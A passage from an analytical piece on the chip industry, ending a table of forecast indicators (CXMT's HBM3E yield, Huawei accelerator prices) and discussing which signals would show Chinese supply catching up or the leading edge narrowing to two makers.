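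| CXMT's yield on HBM3E approaches 70 percent | 20 to 30 percent |
| Huawei cuts the price of its accelerators | A 60 percent rise |

The prices may be the most useful of these, because companies can announce prototypes and capacity targets long before they have anything to sell. If Huawei cut its prices without a fall in demand, it would mean that SMIC and its memory suppliers were finally making enough chips. The clearest sign of further concentration would be Samsung or Intel abandoning its 1.4 nm process, which would leave the leading edge with two makers for the first time.
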